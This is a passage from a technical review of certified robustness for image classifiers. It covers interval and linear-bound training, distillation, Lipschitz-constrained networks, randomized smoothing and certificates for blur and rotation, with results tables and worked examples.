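Tighter bounds can make the loss harder to minimise. CROWN commonly gives an unstable ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 if the upper limit of its input is further from zero than the lower limit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) + 0.1 and z ranges from −1 to 0.99. The slope is 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 0.1. If a small weight update raises the upper limit to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to −0.9. The gradient before the update does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, and in this example the interval bound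 stays at 0.1.

The other explanation is that IBP training pushes a network towards weights for which IBP's bounds are accurate, while training on tighter relaxations does not. IBP's bounds can therefore be nearly exact on a network trained with IBP, even if they are loose on an ordinary network. Propagation tightness, which measures this accuracy, is the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes, with the network treated as locally linear. For example, suppose two inputs can each change by 0.1, and a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and then adds the results. The output is 2x₁, which can change by 0.2, but IBP computes 0.4, so the tightness is 0.5. If all the weights were positive, nothing would cancel and the tightness would be 1.

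That accuracy makes the network less flexible. Mao and colleagues found that, at small perturbation budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a propagation tightness close to zero. This is consistent with the success of the mixed losses, which push less strongly for tight bounds and rely on branch and bound to handle the remaining looseness.

The puzzle may also be narrower than usually stated. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, it clearly beat plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, with 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy against 69.2% and 56.0%. Keeping some weight on the linear bounds until the end of training helped at that budget. At 8/255, the best runs finished on almost pure interval bounds, and the hybrid had no clear advantage.

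### Clean and certified accuracy

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. All rows except SortNet use much the same seven-layer ReLU network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images.

| Training method | Reported by | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Mao and colleagues | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
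| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
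| CC-Dist (distillation) | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT (distillation) | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet (Lipschitz) | De Palma | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At a budget of 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen only from 35.28% with well-tuned IBP to 35.84% with the newest method. Some images may be hard for every method of this kind. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods at a budget of 0.1, and 93 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six. If the methods had failed independently, the expected number would have been about zero.

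Training a network to be provably robust mainly reduces its clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's adversarially trained network had 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack. The certified network had 55.1% and 36.8%, a drop of 23 points on clean images but only about 5 under attack. A classifier that gets 45% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images wrong is far from usable in a vehicle, even if its robustness can be proved.

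Certified training can preserve more clean accuracy when it protects against a narrower threat. Some disturbances, such as a fixed overlay on a camera feed, change every frame in the same way. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train the network on each image using small boxes around perturbations that PGD found for other images in the batch. Clean accuracy was up to 10.3% higher than with conventional certified training, but the method is not designed to protect against a perturbation tailored to one frame.

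### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher is adversarially trained, so it is accurate and robust under attack but hard to verify.

De Palma's CC-Dist penalises the distance, at the input to the last layer, between the teacher's values on the unmodified image and a mixture of the student's values under attack and their interval limits. Averaged over six runs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, only clean accuracy improved. Teachers with ordinary training worked less well.

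AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher out of the interval calculation:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

The student's probabilities on the attacked image should match the teacher's on the original, which gives the gap between the student's scores a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to "car" and 0.1 to "truck", the target gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, a larger gap in favor of the correct class always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

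Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher, code and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.8%, although CC-Dist was almost two points more accurate on clean images. De Palma had reported 64.6% certified accuracy for CC-Dist, so most of the gap may come from the setup. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher could narrow it.

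### What was wrong with earlier comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues argue that misleading comparisons between training methods are common across the whole field. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report only one setting. One method can therefore look better than another only because its developers chose a different balance. Developers also tended to tune their own method more carefully than the older ones they compared it with.

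To correct for this, they gave each method the same budget of 300 automated trials per benchmark and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that it could reach. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and 4 of certified accuracy over its CTBench result. No method was best in every setting. At the smaller perturbation sizes, SABR was better when clean accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP was better when certified accuracy did. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP reached a higher certified accuracy than the reported results for either distillation method. Tuning older methods could probably have produced some of the gains credited to newer ones.

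A more basic fault is that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may have come from training on fewer images, since the validation images were a fifth of the training set. Their main results, like De Palma's, still rely on test-set tuning for comparability, so the figures in the table probably overstate performance somewhat. The standard deviation across repeated training runs was also as high as half a point, which is about the size of many gaps between the leading methods.

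### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A different approach limits how fast the network's scores can change at all. A network F has Lipschitz constant L, in the ℓ2 norm, if

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } \delta .$$

Let m be the winning class's lead over the runner-up. A perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the lead is to lower the winner's score and raise a rival's by the same amount, Lr/√2 each, which reduces the lead by √2 Lr. The answer therefore can't change while r is below

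$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, if L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.2 and 1.4, the certified radius is 0.8/1.414 ≈ 0.57, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the certified radius, because L also grows tenfold. In the ℓ∞ norm, every score can move by the full Lr, so the radius is m/(2L).

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a Lipschitz certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network. A vehicle could therefore, in principle, compute one for every camera frame. By comparison, De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, or 11 seconds per image. Brau and colleagues also point out that a Lipschitz certificate guarantees a stable answer, but that the answer may be wrong.

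Finding a small, valid L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead of 1 would reduce the radius in the earlier example from 0.57 to 0.14.

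Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this waste, because they preserve the length of every vector and their product does too. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most such networks had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by multiplying it by a nearly orthogonal matrix, computed with a few matrix products, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch. The paper also proves that a standard single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so the network uses shifts instead of convolutions. It also leaves out attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

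Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Accuracy was still improving as the networks grew. That radius is small for a large image, though, because when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image it allows each value to change by about two-thirds of one level out of 255.

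SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 8/255, 4.5 points above the best ReLU network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at that budget. SortNet does much worse than the mixed methods at the two smaller budgets, so the better approach depends on the size and norm of the perturbations a system has to withstand. Lipschitz constraints can also be used for segmentation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) builds a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, and reports only a limited increase in training time.

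## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs neither bound propagation, which rarely proves much about large networks, nor Lipschitz constraints, which restrict how a network can be built. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common answer. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small ℓ2 perturbation can change the winner. Earlier papers had proved this with loose guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. The method is for classifiers. Detectors and regression networks need a different way of combining the noisy outputs.

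### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The original network f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy of x:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Each pixel value receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

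$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Doubling σ would double the radius if p stayed the same, but p usually falls as the noise grows.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around the image by δ. Since f could be any function, the proof must cover the worst case, which is the classifier that labels the smallest share of the shifted cloud "car" among all those that label at least a share p of the original cloud "car". An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical hypothesis testing, shows that this classifier answers "car" where the cloud's density falls by the largest factor as it moves. For a Gaussian cloud, that factor depends only on the position along δ, so the worst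 "car" region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. "Car" loses its majority when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, so R equals this distance.

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the cloud by two standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of "car" votes to Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%. At a length of 0.58, the worst-case share is 50%.

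The radius can't be improved without more information about f, because f might be the half-space classifier. Real networks are more complicated, so g often withstands somewhat larger perturbations. A second proof, closer to the Lipschitz certificates above, shows that with added noise, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any network.

### Counting the votes

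Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

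If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "car", p is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57. With 990 votes out of 1,000, p is only 0.976 and the radius is 0.49.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the true probability of "car" were 0.99993, 100,000 votes in a row for "car" would still happen about once in a thousand attempts, so a unanimous vote can't justify a higher p than that. The radius is therefore at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 votes the limit is 3.2σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes, so in practice certifying a larger radius means adding more noise.

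The formula treats all the other classes as a single class, which loses information when the votes are spread among them. If "car" has a probability of 45% and no other class has more than 10%, the formula gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues' more general version, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses a lower limit on the top class's probability and an upper limit on the runner-up's. In this example, it gives a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.25. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), this version is especially useful at high noise levels.

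### A guarantee with a known chance of error

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, that could mean one false certificate every 33 seconds. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the error rate would take far more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With the same 100,000 samples, reducing the permitted error to one in a billion lowers the radius in the 99,000-vote example from 0.57 to 0.56, and the upper limit from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

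The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network inside it. If the base network classifies the unmodified picture as a truck but 99% of its noisy copies as a car, the certificate is for "car".

A deployed system can't compute the smoothed classifier g exactly, so it takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the result is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12% with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

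An attacker can make abstentions more common with perturbations inside the certified radius. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the share of votes for "car" to 63%. A vote of 63 to 37 is not decisive at the 0.1% error level, so the system would abstain. Abstaining is safer than reporting the wrong class, but the planner still needs a way to handle frames without a classification.

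### The time it takes

A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each frame in that time would require three million network passes a second. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card, during which the camera would capture 3,300 frames. A vote over 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds, or between four and five frames. Newer hardware is faster, but recent methods also use larger networks. Developers can realistically certify test images in advance and run a short vote in the vehicle, but the frames captured on the road would then not be certified themselves.

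*Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness makes systems secure, adds that graphics memory limits the size of models that can be certified. It also notes that the annual verification competition doesn't cover smoothing, so there is no comparable record of the computing resources it needs.

Several methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trained networks to predict the radius that sampling would give. The predictions were too high for about a fifth of the test images, by roughly 30% on average, so they can't serve as certificates. *RRISE* (2026) also replaces sampling with one pass through a substitute network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear around the image and calculates the effect of the noise analytically, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. A prediction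 or approximation proves robustness only if its error has a proven limit. The linear approximation could be poor because the added noise moves inputs far from the original image.

### Better votes through training and denoising

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies very noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, its ℓ2 norm is about 97, or 167 times the certified radius of 0.58. Clean photographs contain no comparable noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with the same kind of noise added. Such training may or may not also help against a camera's real noise.

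Adversarial training further improves the base network's votes. SmoothAdv searches for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, then trains the base network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. At a radius of 0.5, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing benefits from adversarial training because it only counts the network's answers, whereas bound propagation proves almost nothing about adversarially trained networks.

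Another option is to remove the noise before classification. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Early denoisers built for this purpose reached 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised that to 71% with publicly available models. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. They chose the step at which the noise level matches σ and had the model estimate the clean image in a single pass.

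Running all the remaining steps gave lower accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps reduce clean accuracy. Even with one step, denoising and classifying an ImageNet image took 1.5 seconds on a data-centre processor, so a camera running at 30 frames per second would capture 45 frames during a single vote.

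The denoiser also makes mistakes. Its output is the original image plus a multiple of the difference between the true noise and the estimated noise, and this error can confuse a classifier trained on clean images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) used a PGD-like search to find noise that made the denoised image hardest to classify, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 42.8% after fine-tuning on images denoised from ordinary random noise.

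Some methods gain accuracy by using far more computation. DensePure runs several denoising steps and a vote for each noisy copy, and can take 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network with no separate denoiser. The network was trained to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, then fine-tuned to predict the class. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than that of the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues, with about 1/85 of the computation. Accuracy was still rising with larger models and training batches, so this approach looks more promising for practical use than adding more denoising.

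### Choosing the noise for each image

Little noise gives good accuracy at small radii but can't certify large ones, while heavy noise can certify larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Choosing σ separately for each image could ease this tradeoff, but doing only that invalidates the certificate, because the proof assumes that g uses the same σ at the original and the perturbed image. If a perturbation also changes σ, the vote uses a different noise distribution and can return a different class. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example in which the class changes within the supposedly certified radius. It also describes a workaround that reserves a region around each image already certified and gives every later image in that region the same class, but this makes the result for an image depend on which images came before it.

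Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ only has to stay constant near the image being certified. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and certify that choice. If the choice of σ = 0.5 is certified up to a radius of 0.9 and the class up to 1.2, the final radius is 0.9, the smaller of the two. The two votes share the permitted error. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing with the same 10,000 samples.

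### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at increasing ℓ2 radii. For the methods with a range in the third column, the noise level changes with the radius, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in the row.

| Method | Reported by | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | Cohen and colleagues | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
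| Diffusion denoising | Carlini and colleagues | 60–83 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 | – |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | – |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |
| Training on denoiser errors | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68–79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

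The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 test images. The standard error at 74% is more than four points, so the lead over diffusion denoising at a radius of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The leads at radii of 1.5 and 3 are too large to be easily explained by chance.

Dual smoothing did worse than diffusion denoising with a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, even though only dual smoothing used a fine-tuned classifier. Its advantage is that the same system also certifies some images at a radius of 2, where diffusion denoising with that fixed σ certifies none. Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. These are relative improvements, equivalent to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At a radius of 2, Multiscale did much better than dual smoothing (25.2% against 17.0%).

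### Randomness inside the network

Noise can also be added to the network's internal layers. Several defences of this kind had no certificate, and attackers defeated many of them by averaging over the randomness. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to combine internal randomness with a Lipschitz certificate. Their design, HyCAS, replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel branches whose weights can't lengthen a vector. Each branch multiplies its output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the unmasked output. One branch also uses randomly drawn filters. Dhar and colleagues state that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. If so, a quarter of the gap between the two highest average scores would be a valid ℓ2 radius.

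That claim does not follow from their argument. When the mask values are all 1, the addition doubles the output, so each block can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, and ten consecutive blocks can have a constant of 1,024. Dhar and colleagues themselves write that one type of branch multiplies the network's constant by up to 2.

Some of the HyCAS results are also hard to reconcile with ordinary smoothing. The paper reports 8.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, but 100,000 votes can certify at most 3.8σ. For standard smoothing on ImageNet, the paper lists 0% at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%. The HyCAS certificates are therefore best disregarded until someone corrects the proof. Voting over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise would still give a valid certificate for such a network, because the smoothing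 theorem allows the base classifier to be random.

### Weak protection when every pixel can change

An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a much smaller radius. If each of d values changes by up to ε, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.58, that is 2.7 levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 levels on a 224 × 224 colour image. On a 1920 × 1080 camera frame it is 0.06 levels, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

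Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 votes, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6 times the full range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise distribution that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness within radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d for nearly all pixels, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

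The limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) applies only to methods that use nothing but the probability of the correct class, so methods that use more information about the network could certify larger radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one such method, double sampling, which also measures the network's predictions under a second, truncated noise distribution. Its developers proved that it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would cancel the loss.

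Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging each 2 × 2 block halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the coarse content. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both double, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is their ratio, stays the same instead of shrinking. This helps with a truck that fills half the frame, but not with a distant pedestrian only a few pixels wide, because there are too few pixels to average.

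### The loss of accuracy and a misleading metric

Smoothing reduces accuracy on unmodified images, and more noise reduces it further. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on ImageNet by itself. With denoising and smoothing, accuracy fell to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest.

One cause is that classes with small regions shrink or disappear, which *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line and the base classifier predicts "cyclist" only within an interval of length 1. With σ = 0.25, an input in the middle of the interval gets 95% of its votes for "cyclist". With σ = 1 it gets 38%, and the smoothed classifier never predicts "cyclist", even though the base classifier is right every time.

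Many papers rank methods by average certified radius, which can hide such losses. It is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a classifier that always gives the same answer can score arbitrarily high with enough noise samples. Its votes are unanimous, so the radii for images in that class keep growing as samples are added.

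They compared such a classifier with one that gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 50 samples per image, the useless classifier scores higher than the useful one, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples it scores lower, 0.750 to 0.756. With 200 it scores higher again, 0.913 to 0.909, and it continues to score higher with more than 200.

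Average certified radius also rises with improvement on images that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an image with p below one half contributes nothing. Sun and colleagues found that every advanced training method they tested was less accurate than plain noise training on hard images, where the correct class gets few votes. They then set a new record for average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and giving more weight to easy ones. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p across the test set instead. This would be much more informative for a vehicle, because the hard images might well be those of pedestrians at dusk.

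## Certificates for blur, camera motion, rotation and patches

Ordinary disturbances easily exceed the perturbation budgets used so far. A 3 × 3 blur lowers the value of a white line one pixel wide on black asphalt from 255 to 85, a change of 170 levels, while the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows 8. But for a given image, the strength of the blur determines how every pixel changes. Some certificates therefore cover a range of a physical parameter, such as blur strength or rotation angle, instead of a range for each pixel.

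### From pixel budgets to physical parameters

Let T(x, κ) be the image x after a disturbance with parameter κ, for example a rotation by κ degrees. The network f is robust over a range B if

$$f(T(x,\kappa))_y > f(T(x,\kappa))_c\quad\text{for every }\kappa\in B\text{ and every class }c\neq y .$$

The set of disturbed images has as many dimensions as κ, often just one, but it can be strongly curved. For example, suppose a strip of three pixels has a bright spot on the first, (1, 0, 0). As the camera turns, the spot moves to the second pixel and then to the third. Halfway through the first move, interpolation gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The path bends at (0, 1, 0), whereas a straight line from start to finish would pass through (0.5, 0, 0.5), which no turn of the camera produces. An ℓ∞ ball around the original strip needs a radius of 1 to contain the path, and a ball that large contains every possible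 strip, including a blank one. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) makes the same argument for real images, where a norm ball large enough to contain the new views is too loose to prove anything useful.

Having few parameters also makes it practical for a verifier to split the input range, which is infeasible when every pixel varies separately.

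### Blur as an extra layer

To blur an image, a program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the blur's kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make each weight a linear function of a strength z, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full blur). In a 3 × 3 motion blur along a diagonal, the centre pixel has a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have z/3 each. A pixel with a value of 0.9 and diagonal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.6 becomes

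$$\big(1-\tfrac{2z}{3}\big)\,0.9+\tfrac z3\,0.3+\tfrac z3\,0.6 = 0.9-0.3z .$$

Every pixel of the blurred image is a constant plus a multiple of z, so the set of blurred images is a straight line segment. Brückner and Lomuscio add a linear layer before the network, with z as its only input. For the pixel above, the layer's weight is −0.3 and its bias is 0.9. An ordinary verifier can then bound the outputs of the combined network, splitting the range of z where the bounds are too loose.

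The test used a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters and 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The table shows how many of those images were proved safe at every strength from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Box blur | Motion blur, 0° | Motion blur, 45° | Motion blur, 90° | Motion blur, 135° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 32 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 | 46 |
| 5 × 5 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 | 43 |
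| 7 × 7 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every remaining image, leaving no case open. That is unusual for a network of this size and shows how much having a single input parameter helps. A 9-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so some of the failures in the last row probably involve images that a person couldn't recognise either. The direction of the blur can also matter a lot. On small digit classifiers with a 9-pixel kernel, the verifier proved 36 of 45 cases for motion blur at 90° but only 13 at 135°.

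An older method tried to cover all kernels of a given size at once by letting each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. A successful proof would cover even blurs that nobody had specified in advance. However, when Brückner and Lomuscio ran the method on their four benchmarks, it produced no proofs, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

The strength z controls how visible the blur is, rather than how far the camera moves. At z = 0.5, a 9-pixel motion blur produces the sharp image with a faint 9-pixel streak on top. A camera that moves about half as far during the exposure produces a 5-pixel streak and no sharp image. This result is outside the verified set and needs a separate query. The kernel is also the same everywhere in the image, although from a moving car the roadside blurs more than the horizon.

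*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies certified training to this kind of disturbance, with motion blur from a shaking camera as its motivating example. In principle, the extra layer lets a training program compute the certified losses described earlier over a range of z. Plain interval bounds would lose much of the advantage because they treat the pixels as independent after the first layer. Short ranges of z would preserve more of it.

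### Rotation, scaling and shear

To find a pixel's value in a rotated image, a program turns the pixel's position back by the angle θ and interpolates between the nearest pixels of the original. As θ changes, the value p(θ) follows a curve with many bends. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines:

$$\underline{A}\,\theta+\underline{B}\;\le\;p(\theta)\;\le\;\overline{A}\,\theta+\overline{B}.$$

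It finds each line in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit the closest line that stays on the correct side of all the samples.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the curve and the line as the angle changes.
3. Use that constant to bound how far the curve might cross the line between samples, and shift the line by that amount.

The middle pixel of the three-pixel strip shows why the third step is necessary. When the spot has moved by t pixels, with t between 0 and 2, the middle value is 1 − |t − 1|. Samples at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 give 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first step draws a flat upper line at 0.5, below the peak of 1. The value changes by at most 1 per pixel of movement. If the program divides the range into four equal parts, the highest value at a midpoint is 0.75, and no point is more than 0.25 from a midpoint. The curve therefore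 can't exceed 1, and raising the line to 1 makes it valid.

A bounding method such as CROWN then takes the lines as input. The lines are tighter over short ranges, so tools usually divide the range of angles and verify each piece separately. In the strip, splitting at t = 1 makes the middle value exactly linear on each side.

DeepG is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) removed this optimisation in *Certified geometric robustness*. Their group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, aims to verify runway detectors. They proved that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sample, so their tool, Super-DeepG, evaluates a simple formula for each sample and keeps the best result. It also replaces the repeated splitting in DeepG's third step with one fine grid. A graphics processor can run both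 calculations for all pixels at once.

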